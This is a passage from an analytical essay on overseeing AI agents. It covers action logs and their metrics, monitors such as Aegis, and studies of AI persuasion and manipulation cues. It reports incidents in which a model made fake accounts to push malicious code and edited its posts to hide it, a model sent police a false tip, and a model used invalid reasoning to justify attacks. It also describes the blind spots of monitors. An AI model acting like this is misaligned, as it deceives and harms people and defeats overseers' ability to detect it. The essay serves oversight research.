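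Recording who asked for an action can require several names. Nian and colleagues describe a chain from the user to the agent, then to an add-on, a tool and an outside service. Logs often identify only the component that carried out the action. If the assistant had passed the job to a second AI and the log named only that one, an investigator would start by examining the wrong AI.

The link to the earlier step matters when an agent tries an action more than once. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email and a policy check blocks it. The agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves it. An investigator who sees only the sent email cannot tell whether the agent followed the rules from the start or found a way around them.

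The log also needs protection from later editing, especially if the company that keeps it is the one under investigation. Nian and colleagues rank four levels of protection. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, nobody can delete or reorder entries. At the third, each entry carries a digital fingerprint that depends on the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. At the highest, digital signatures let an outsider verify the log without relying on the company's systems. If a company signs its log a month late, the signature doesn't rule out edits made during that month.

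### The case for counting tool calls

Two people who read the same log will count the same number of transfers, because the software that runs the tool marks where each action begins and ends. This is an advantage over labelling talk, where Core and Allen's coders agreed only slightly more often than chance on whether a speaker had made an offer or a commitment.

An overseer can also check a log entry against outside records. The fund's own ledger, for example, shows whether 8,000 pounds arrived at 16:41. There is no such record for checking whether "Do you want to still be renting at fifty?" was a fair question. If the log and the ledger disagree, the overseer has found a fault without interpreting anyone's words. If the log also names everyone in the chain, the overseer knows whom to ask about the fault.

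A tool call is also only a request until other software carries it out, which gives an overseer time to stop it. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that holds each call, checks it against the rules, and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, far too short for a user to notice. However, 48 attacks is a small test, and Aegis comes from the same research group. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier already in use that blocks a call before it runs and alerts a human if a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment.

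A monitor could hold back a chat reply in the same way, but judging whether a sentence manipulates someone is usually slower and less certain than checking whether a transfer exceeds a limit.

### Why the unit is the policy-relevant action

Nian and colleagues want a log that lets an investigator reach a verdict. The verdict has to state what the action was, in what context it happened, whether it complied with a given rule, who was responsible, and how far the evidence can be trusted. The log therefore needs entries for what they call policy-relevant actions, which include tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers from one agent to another. It leaves out the model's internal states.

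Nian and colleagues consider rules that a program can check, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Checking such a rule against a log has three possible results: the agent complied, the agent violated the rule, or the log lacks the information to decide. They prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, the rule is undecidable however many events the log holds.

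Suppose the investment company has two rules:

- A transfer above 5,000 pounds needs the customer's approval. The approval field settles this, and the assistant complied.
- The assistant must not make a transfer after giving the customer a false deadline. No field holds what the assistant said about deadlines or whether it was true, so the log cannot settle this for any customer.

More entries with the same fields would not make the second rule decidable. Nian and colleagues accept this limit. They list rules that depend on meaning as an open problem, and give the example of a rule against disclosing information that could identify a customer.

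### Coverage and fidelity

An appendix to the paper defines two measures of how well a log records actions. Action Coverage Rate (ACR) is the share of relevant steps that appear in the log at all:

ACR = number of relevant steps with at least one recorded field / number of relevant steps

Record Fidelity (RF) measures how complete the entries are. For each step s that appears in the log, let F(s) be the smallest set of fields that an investigator would need to reconstruct its effect, and let L(s) be the fields the log contains. If n steps appear in the log, then

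RF = (1/n) × Σ |F(s) ∩ L(s)| / |F(s)|

The fraction is the share of the necessary fields that the log preserves for one step, and RF is the average of these shares.

In a longer session, the investment assistant might look up information before the transfer and send an email afterwards. Reconstructing each step might require four fields: the tool, the arguments, the result and the time.

| Step | Fields in the log | Share |
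|---|---|---|
| Looks up the user's balance | All four | 1 |
| Looks up the risky fund's product record | Tool and time | 0.5 |
| Requests approval through the app | All four | 1 |
| Transfers the money | Tool, arguments and time | 0.75 |
| Emails a confirmation | No entry | Not included |

Four of the five steps appear, so ACR = 4/5 = 0.8. The email doesn't affect fidelity, because RF averages only over steps that appear:

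RF = (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 0.75) / 4 ≈ 0.81

The log lacks the product record that the assistant received, which would show whether it had any basis for the deadline. It also lacks the result of the transfer, so nobody can confirm "Done". Both scores look respectable despite these gaps. RF gives every step the same weight and every necessary field within a step the same weight, so a missing result lowers the score as much for a transfer as for a balance lookup. Nian and colleagues let each deployer decide what score is good enough and acknowledge that they have no evidence to guide the choice.

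ACR and RF can differ widely. A log that records every call but omits each call's arguments, output and approval has an ACR of 1 and an RF close to 0.

A log's coverage and fidelity also depend on who decides which steps are relevant. Nian and colleagues leave this to the deployment, which will often mean the company. If the investment company decided that only transfers were relevant, the same log would have a coverage of 1 and a fidelity of 0.75.

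When a session has no relevant steps to record, the paper sets both measures to 1 by convention. If the assistant gives the false deadline and the user then moves the money by hand, the assistant has used no tools, so its empty log gets a perfect score of 1 on both measures.

### What developers and lawmakers ask for

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents to see what an outsider could learn from them. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest included technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. The table shows how many documents described each function.

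| Function | Clearly | Partly | Unclear or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Limits on its authority | 17 | 38 | 8 |
| A check placed before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 16 |
| A check by something independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 22 |
| A way to undo or repair an action | 2 | 38 | 22 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

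Three rows add up to 62 because one document was not applicable. The standard for "clearly" was strict. A general promise to keep a human in the loop counted as a check before an action only if the document made clear when the check took place and for which actions. Asking the same model again didn't automatically count as an independent check.

The figure for tools is high partly because Shi and DiFranzo only included documents that described at least one mechanism connecting a model to the outside world. This selection doesn't explain why traces were so much clearer than checks. A more likely explanation is that researchers need traces to debug an agent and report its results, but have little reason to describe an appeals procedure in a paper about a new agent. Shi and DiFranzo stress that their figures cover only what the documents disclose, and that companies may have controls they don't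 publish. One person did most of the coding, and there is no estimate of how often a second coder would have agreed.

Even a clear record of approval can be misleading. Shi and DiFranzo think that "shall I proceed?" may not give a customer enough information before a purchase, and that the agent should first show the exact terms, the final price and any restrictions. The user of the investment app said "Fine, do it" with even less information, right after a false deadline. The approval field shows that the user agreed but not what persuaded them. In the log, this transfer looks more proper than an honest one whose approval somebody forgot to record.

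The EU AI Act also leaves open much of what a log must contain. Article 12 will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events relevant to identifying risks, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and monitoring how it operates in use. Only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data does the article list minimum contents, which are when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Article 12 doesn't specifically mention what a system says to its user, so a company could argue either way about whether a sales pitch is a relevant event. An assistant that sells funds also doesn't obviously fall into a high-risk category.

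### Tool calls that say something

Agents also use tools to talk to people. An agent can post a comment, send an email or fill in a form through a tool call, and in that text it can assert, promise or threaten just as it can in a chat reply. Two incidents from July 2026 show that the text can be a large part of the action.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how well seven models could solve hacking challenges. It gave them open internet access and ran them without their developers' usual filters against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions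 in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair," according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). When somebody publicly challenged the code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

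Much of this consists of tool calls that create accounts and post comments, which people routinely do on such sites. The pressure came from what the comments said and whom they claimed to be from. A comment from an invented supporter makes a false claim about who is speaking, and may also be a request to approve the code. "I don't think your warning is fair" is a protest, like "You can't do that" in Austin's example. A monitor could count the accounts and comments correctly without detecting the pressure.

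A full log would preserve the evidence if it recorded the original text of each post and nobody could alter the entries. The agent's later edits would then change only what visitors to the site saw. AISI's count also shows that the tool call isn't always a convenient unit for investigators. Creating fake identities and arguing with a maintainer takes many calls, but the report counts 19 actions in total and groups them into a few connected behaviours.

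In the other incident, the whole action consisted of filling in and submitting one form. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) dates the incident to 18 July. One page, about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", named the area around a street mentioned on the page, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the site contained no description of the perpetrator. The police said that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators.

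A log would show that one form was submitted successfully. As a speech act, the tip is a false assertion, made without evidence by an AI that could not have been on the street. It also presupposes that a description exists, so an officer who doubted the sighting might still have looked for the description.

Bot Mutiny also reports the instructions Anthropic had given the model, which banned logins, purchases, new accounts, the entry of personal data and destructive submissions, but not form submissions in general. A program can recognise a login or a purchase from the type of call, but whether a submission is destructive depends on its content and who will read it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) classes the tip as submitting "a sensitive form" on a real website. A monitor would again need to know what the form was for to apply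 that description.

When an agent uses a web browser, even the boundaries of an action can be unclear. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a trace may record every click and screenshot but omit what a field or button means to the organisation behind the page. The same click on "submit" can send a newsletter request or a witness statement.

### Coding the investment conversation

The assistant used a tool only once in the invented conversation, so its log has one entry.

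| Turn | Log entry | What an overseer can check |
|---|---|---|
| A1: three favourable figures | None | Nothing |
| A2: "Do you want to still be renting at fifty?" | None | Nothing |
| A3: the offer closes at five | None | Nothing |
| A4: "Done" | Transfer of 8,000 pounds, approved and completed | The amount, the time, the approval and whether the money arrived |

The entry shows that "Done" was true, which none of the labels for talk could show. But it records only an authorised, approved and successful transfer, not the three turns that led to it. If the assistant had told the user to ring their sister and made the same transfer the next day, the entry would differ only in its date and times.

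An analyst might learn more from a large collection of entries. If the assistant regularly invented a five o'clock deadline, transfers would bunch in the hour before five, and the analyst could notice the pattern without reading any conversations. A genuine daily cut-off for orders would produce the same pattern, so the analyst would still have to read some conversations to find the cause.

### Storing the words as well

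Defenders of action logs can reply that the log should store messages too. Surapani and colleagues already count sending a message as a tool call. If the assistant had emailed the user to say that the offer closed at five, the log would have an entry containing that sentence. The same sentence in the chat window leaves no entry, although the same person reads it and may act on it in the same way. This difference makes little sense for overseeing persuasion. The company could remove it by treating every chat reply as a call to a "send message" tool, which would put A1 to A4 in the log.

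The log would now have five entries, four labelled "send message" and one labelled "transfer". To find the false deadline, the overseer would have to search the logged messages for something like "a claim about a deadline that the product record doesn't support". That describes a type of assertion or a manipulative cue, so the overseer needs one of those other units, as well as the log, to pick out the act.

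The police tip shows that a company can log an AI's action without noticing it. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model submitted it.

Finding an action in stored transcripts can require a very large search. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search for cases where its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known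 incidents but no others as serious.

The first pass was practical because internet access leaves recognisable traces in the text. A false deadline is less distinctive, since honest assistants also write "closes at five today". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also scanned around 40,000 old transcripts from its archive, containing close to four million messages, for behaviour like that in the July incident. AISI could use that incident as an example to guide the search.

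Yu recommends storing the agent's reasoning, but that reasoning doesn't reliably explain what the agent did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated versions of the AISI test. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such justifications could make monitoring more difficult. An overseer who believed the stored reasoning might conclude that no real person was involved.

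Keeping the full text also raises privacy concerns. Nian and colleagues note that detailed logs can conflict with data protection rules that require organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and they suggest selective recording as one remedy. For example, the investment company might keep only the messages from the ten minutes before each transfer. That would probably preserve A1 to A3. But if the user had closed the chat after A3 and moved the money by hand, the company would have kept none of those messages.

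## Does the form of a message predict its effect?

A company that stores everything its assistant writes still has to decide what to look for. Speech acts, dialogue acts and lists of manipulative cues all describe forms a message can take, such as a false assertion or an appeal to guilt. An overseer who counts these forms usually assumes that an assistant with a higher count does more to change what people think and do. Testing this assumption requires measuring propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, separately from efficacy, which is how often people's beliefs or behaviour change after talking to it.

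### An experiment with 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). Each participant gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then gave their opinion again. About a third learned by turning over cards with short written arguments. The others had at least five exchanges with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side.

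In half of these conversations, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative cues. In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. If influence depends on the cues, the model should have influenced more people when told to use them.

The finance experiments closely resembled the invented conversation about the investment app. People divided an imaginary 1,000 pounds between a stable fund and a risky one, and the AI argued for whichever fund the researchers had assigned it.

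The researchers measured both belief and behaviour in two ways. People who began on the other side counted as having changed their belief if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who were neutral or already leaned the AI's way counted if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end, for example from 60 to 80. One measure of behaviour was a commitment that cost nothing, such as signing a petition or asking to see a financial adviser. For the other, people had to donate part of a bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra pound on the chosen investment strategy, or give up part of a bonus to try a food supplement. The groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers told everyone this afterwards.

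### How well a judge can spot cues

A second language model, the judge, read every AI reply in the policy experiments and marked which of eight cues each one contained. On clear examples labelled by university experts, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. It found 93.8% of the real cues, and 92.8% of its flags were correct.

The judge did much worse on a set of harder replies, all of which an earlier version of it had flagged, and matched human labellers only 57% of the time. Experts also relabelled a small number of these replies. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 when people agree no more than chance predicts. Alpha was 0.15 between the experts and the judge, and −0.046 between the experts and lay people. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has a more stable idea of the cues than lay people do. With agreement this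 low, it seems at least as likely that nobody has a stable idea of what counts in a borderline case.

### More cues, similar outcomes

The table gives the results for public policy. The percentages for beliefs and behaviour come from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

| Measure | AI told to use cues | AI given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with at least one cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not applicable |
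| Opponents who changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Others whose view became much stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The model used cues in more than three times as many replies when told to, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two AI conditions. The true difference in cue use may have been larger. The judge's scores on clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of replies without a cue. Correcting for its errors with the formula used earlier for rare labels gives cue rates of roughly 29% when the model was told to use cues and 5% in the other condition.

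The cues may still have had some effect. The AI with the cue instructions did slightly better on all four outcomes. Its lead for changing sides was about 3.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of six points either way, so the instructions could have won over up to nine more people in every hundred. But an overseer who had seen only the cue counts would have expected a far bigger difference than that.

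In the other two subjects, the instruction to use cues made a difference to some belief measures. In finance, the AI told to use cues strengthened the views of 49% of those who already leaned its way, compared with 42% for the AI that had only the goal. In health it was ahead on both belief measures, at 59% against 50% for strengthened views and 55% against 41% for changing sides. The health AI with only a goal strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did. Across all three subjects, the instruction to use cues made a significant difference to three of the six belief measures and to none of the six behavioural ones.

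Akbulut and colleagues had validated the judge only on policy conversations, so they didn't count cues in the finance and health ones, and whether cues caused the differences there is unknown. In health, people also rated the AI given only a goal as less knowledgeable, at 2.8 out of 5 compared with 3.3 for the other AI, whose longer instructions may have given it more to say.

Efficacy also varied by country. Of 24 comparisons between India and either the UK or the US, 22 showed a significant difference. People in India were more willing to sign up or pay in the policy and health experiments, although fewer of them strengthened their views. These comparisons include the people who read cards, so they partly reflect how each population responds to such tasks in general. Even so, an overseer who learned from British users how much a cue matters could not assume it matters as much to Indian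 users.

An earlier trial, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), had a similar design and result. It compared a neutral AI, an AI with a hidden manipulative goal, and an AI with the same goal plus a set of psychological strategies. In financial decisions, 31.7% of people switched to the best option after talking to the neutral AI, compared with 5.3% for the AI with the hidden goal and 4.4% for the one that also had strategies. In emotional scenarios, the figures were 28.2%, 11.7% and 13.0%. The hidden goal accounted for most of the difference, and the strategies added little or nothing.

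### Which cues went with change

In the policy conversations, Akbulut and colleagues also found that people were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the AI encouraged them to when it appealed to fear or guilt. People were more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on other people and institutions.

These correlations are weak evidence. Testing eight cues against four outcomes would produce 32 correlations, and one or two of those would pass the usual significance test by luck. The researchers left out the rarest cues, but they didn't correct for the number of tests. The judge's mistakes on borderline replies would also make any real relationship harder to detect.

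A more serious problem is that nobody assigned the cues at random within a conversation. A model may press harder when someone resists, and that can make an effective tactic look useless. Suppose an AI talks to 100 receptive people and 100 resistant ones, and appeals to fear with 10 of the receptive people and 50 of the resistant ones. Suppose also that the appeal raises the chance of a change of mind from 60% to 70% among receptive people and from 20% to 30% among resistant ones.

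- Of the 60 people who hear the appeal, 7 + 15 = 22 change their minds, or 37%.
- Of the 140 who don't, 54 + 10 = 64 change their minds, or 46%.

The appeal helped with both kinds of people, but in the data it is correlated with less change. The negative correlations for fear and guilt could have arisen this way. The comparison between the two AI conditions doesn't have this weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions.

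### When the strongest lever is information

The eight cues don't include selective evidence, which would have been hard to study here because every version of the experiment, even the cards, favoured one answer. The AI that had only a goal used none of the cues in about 91% of its replies and still won over far more opponents than the cards did, so something other than the eight cues must have been persuading people.

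In the largest study of AI persuasion, factual claims appeared to predict a message's effect. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025, later published in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 people in the UK each talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model tried to persuade each person of an assigned position, and people rated their agreement with it before and after. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

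In each conversation, the researchers gave the model one of eight instructions on how to persuade, chosen at random. The basic instruction was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from persuasion research, such as storytelling or moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's moral values. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Moral reframing and deep canvassing, a technique campaigners use on doorsteps, did worse than the basic instruction.

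The researchers then counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than 10 otherwise. Across the study's combinations of model, training and instruction, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect. Among models fully trained by their developers, it explained 75%.

In another part of the study, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, they had open models write at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. Although this method didn't select replies for their facts, the result was similar. The persuasive effect rose by 2.3 points, and the chosen replies contained more factual claims.

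The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, but for that version of GPT-4o the figure fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use information. Almost 30% of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive combinations the researchers could identify.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. Telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across the whole study, false claims also added no persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The most likely explanation for the false claims is that a model that has to produce many claims runs out of true ones.

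### Why labels struggle with facts

A factual claim is a representative in Searle's scheme, a statement in DAMSL and an "inform" in the ISO standard. These are among the most common labels. If facts influence people most, a coder would give the most influential moments of a conversation the same label as the most ordinary ones. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations with an AI, shows that such a label would do little to narrow a search for the influential moments. The AI used evidence in 88% and 98% of conversations when it argued for one side or the other, but also in 73% when it had no side to argue. Two other techniques, reframing what the user said and validating the user's feelings, appeared in nearly every conversation, whatever the AI was trying to do.

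A count of plain statements might still predict how much people change their minds, perhaps better than a count of manipulative cues. But it wouldn't show whether they should have changed their minds, because honest teachers and doctors also persuade people with facts. To find the harm, an overseer has to know which of the AI's statements are false and which facts it left out.

This makes the first turn of the investment conversation more suspicious than it looked. A1 gave three accurate figures in favour of the risky fund, but the user was still hesitating afterwards and agreed only after the false deadline in A3. The figures may have done much to persuade the user, and the deadline may only have hurried a decision the user was already making. The judge's eight cues would flag A3 and possibly A2 but miss A1.

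### Slowing the AI down

The later study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence about why facts might matter. It tested AI models against people with proven skill at persuasion, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for them. Coaching narrowed the gap only slightly.

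The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers then made the AI write short replies and wait before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of factual claims it made per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. People who talked to the slower AI rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much.

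This experiment changed the length, the delay and the number of claims together, so it can't show that the claims alone made the difference. Still, across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in average effect, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. But an overseer deciding whether to step into a conversation has to predict what one person will do, which is much harder than predicting the average for a group.

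The overseer also can't rely on users to complain about false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The AI's persuasive effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when people were asked again five to ten months later.

### Evidence against the simple story

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that telling a model to use information does not always make it more persuasive. They ran two experiments with 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on college tuition for immigrants. They compared a plain instruction to persuade with an instruction to use information, which in the first experiment was identical to the one from the 2025 study. Over all models, the information instruction had no advantage. It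 raised the effect from 17 points to 20 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut it from 20 points to 11 with GPT-5.

Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Using sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people's opinions moved. Suggesting something the person could do, such as signing a petition, was associated with the largest changes, and arguing against the person's views was associated with smaller ones. They warn that the AI's strategy may depend on how receptive the person is. An AI has more reason to suggest signing a petition once the person has been persuaded, and more reason to rebut when the person keeps objecting.

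The instruction to use information is a stronger test, because the researchers in both studies assigned it at random. The two results therefore conflict, and the best available explanation is the difference between models. The comparison with debaters doesn't resolve this conflict, because every model in its political conversations had instructions to use information.

What a message's form predicts also depends on which effect is measured. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), 14,779 people talked to an AI that tried to get them to sign a real petition. Telling the AI to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, and the best strategy, which combined all the others, raised it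 by 24. The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that got the most signatures. Eight strategies are too few to rule out a moderate link between the two effects, but a strong one is unlikely. The user of the investment app lost control of the decision by acting, so evidence about signatures may be more relevant to that case than evidence about opinions.

Some influence is hard to detect from the wording. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people choose an e-book with the help of either a search engine or an AI. The researchers had picked a fifth of the catalogue at random to be "sponsored". People chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time with the search engine and 61.2% with an AI that promoted sponsored books. Most didn't notice any steering, and when the AI had instructions to hide its intent, under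 10% detected it. The researchers could measure the influence because they counted which books people chose. A shop that logged purchases could find the same pattern without labelling any sentences, if it randomly varied which books the AI promoted.

### What a count of cues is good for

One reply is that a count of cues was never meant to predict effects. Akbulut and colleagues use it to measure process harm, which manipulation does even when it fails. An overseer has good reason to record the false deadline and prevent a repeat, even if the user answers "I'll ring my sister anyway".

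The question also matters in practice because, before releasing a model, a developer can observe what it writes but not what will happen to the people who use it. Akbulut and colleagues hoped that if cues predicted outcomes, developers could use them as an early measure of a model's likely impact, but their results give this little support. Cues could still count as misconduct without predicting outcomes, just as a lie is still wrong when nobody believes it.

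A company that cut its assistant's cue rate from 30% to 9% could fairly say that the assistant had become more honest or more respectful, but not that it had become less influential. In the policy experiments, a gap of that size came with almost no difference in what people believed or did.

### Comparing units on the same conversations

The most direct way to choose between units would be to code the same conversations under several of them and see which best predicts what people go on to do. No published study appears to have compared any two of speech acts, dialogue acts, latent actions and action logs this way. Yuan and colleagues came close in their work on online quarrels, where they compared forecasts made with and without speech acts, but they were predicting hostile comments between people.

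The closest evidence on AI persuasion comes from the study with the debaters, in which Hackenburg and colleagues measured the same conversations by factual claims, by words, and by markers of conviction, such as hedges and words that strengthen a statement. Claims were more strongly related to persuasion than words were. The markers of conviction didn't explain the AI's advantage, although one of them had helped explain an AI advantage over paid human persuaders in an earlier study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). All three measure wording, so the result doesn't show how learned codes or logs would perform.

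The scoring model from the 2025 study suggests that such a comparison would be worth making. It learned to pick more persuasive replies from the text alone, without a list of acts or cues, so the text of a message holds some information about its effect. How much of that information each unit keeps is still an open question.

Outsiders will find it hard to run the comparison, because they would need transcripts matched with what each person believed or did afterwards. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their measurements and 24 sample conversations from the study with the debaters. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't allow them to release the remaining transcripts, partly because the transcripts contain personal data and partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive AI. Akbulut and colleagues say they aim to release their data, which would let other researchers recode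 the conversations using a different unit.

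## Does harm lie in single turns or in whole conversations?

Anyone who recodes those conversations also has to decide how much of each one to judge at a time. A single sentence that gives a false deadline is wrong wherever it appears in the conversation. But a hundred kind replies can together make a user dependent on a chatbot, even if no single reply is wrong.

The main reason to judge single turns is that an overseer can act sooner. A monitor can score a reply as soon as the model writes it, and an overseer can then withhold or correct that reply, or change the next one. In the investment conversation, a rating of the whole exchange would arrive only after A4, when the money had already moved.

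People who prefer to judge whole conversations point out that some serious harms are patterns. "I'm always here for you" is a kind message after a bad day, but it is more worrying if a chatbot writes it every night to someone who has stopped seeing friends. Asking an assistant to word one awkward message saves ten minutes, but someone who has it word every message to their partner has given up something more important.

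### Eight behaviours in a single reply

Akpinar and colleagues at Microsoft agree that psychological harm can build up over time and depends on the person. They score single replies anyway, because the harm itself seldom shows in a transcript, and suggest adding up the detections later. Their study, from November 2026, covers eight behaviours that they call risk factors:

- Claiming consciousness, for example by writing that it wants to keep existing.
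- Claiming human experience, such as a childhood, a sister or a career.
- Claiming a physical body, as in "I am sitting next to you".
- Claiming emotions. "I miss you" counts, but "I'm happy to help" is ordinary politeness.
- Reinforcing attachment, by asking the user to stay or come back because the AI needs it.
- Encouraging the user to replace people with AI.
- Promising unconditional agreement, as in "I will always back you up".
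- Encouraging privacy violations, such as secretly tracking a partner.

Labelled examples of these behaviours are scarce, so the researchers generated conversations designed to provoke them, which produced 47,062 replies. A language model checked nearly every reply for all eight behaviours, voting three times on each, and found the behaviour in 2.7% of these checks. A human annotator then repeated 2,959 of the checks and agreed with the model on 92.4% of them. Because there was only one annotator, this agreement rate doesn't show whether a second person would have made the same judgements.

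The best detector works in two stages. A classifier that needs little compute picks out replies that might show a behaviour, and a language model then checks only those. On replies with human labels, averaged over the eight behaviours, 86% of the detector's flags were correct (precision) and it found 76% of the real cases (recall). On WildChat, a large public collection of chatbot conversations, the first stage reduced the language model's work by 97%. All the detectors tested did worst on claims of emotion, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, below 0.58.

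The detector flagged 1.5% of a sample of WildChat replies and 14.9% of 6,237 replies from *DelusionEval* (2026), a test set built from the chat logs of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The *DelusionEval* replies came from 705 conversations, and the flagged ones clustered. After a reply that reinforced attachment, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as an average one to do the same. Claims of emotion clustered least, at 3.6 times. Different behaviours also appeared together in the same reply far more often than by chance. Encouragement to violate privacy was too rare to measure.

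A behaviour may cluster in a conversation because one reply leads to the next, or because the conversation invites the behaviour throughout. If a user has asked a chatbot to play a girlfriend, every reply may claim emotions even though none of them caused the next. Akpinar and colleagues compare each behaviour with its average rate across all the conversations, which can't separate these explanations. *DelusionEval* uses a method that could help. It gives a model the same recent messages with more or less of the earlier conversation, and a further analysis adjusts for how often the chatbot had already shown the behaviour.

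Lying about a deadline is not one of the eight factors, so this detector should flag nothing in the investment conversation. Akpinar and colleagues don't present the eight factors as a complete list.

### How acceptable replies can add up

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who weighs evidence perfectly but doesn't know that the chatbot aims to please. The user says which of two possibilities they believe. The chatbot then sometimes chooses whatever claim, true or false, will most strengthen that belief. After each reply, the user revises their belief by the standard rule:

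new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a user gives a false belief a 10% chance of being true, and each reply offers evidence that seems 1.5 times as likely if the belief is true as if it is false. The user's confidence rises to 14% after one reply, 87% after ten, and 99.7% after twenty, though no single reply raises it by more than about ten percentage points. The paper calls rising confidence in a false belief a delusional spiral, and calls the spiral catastrophic if the user becomes confident enough that they might act dangerously.

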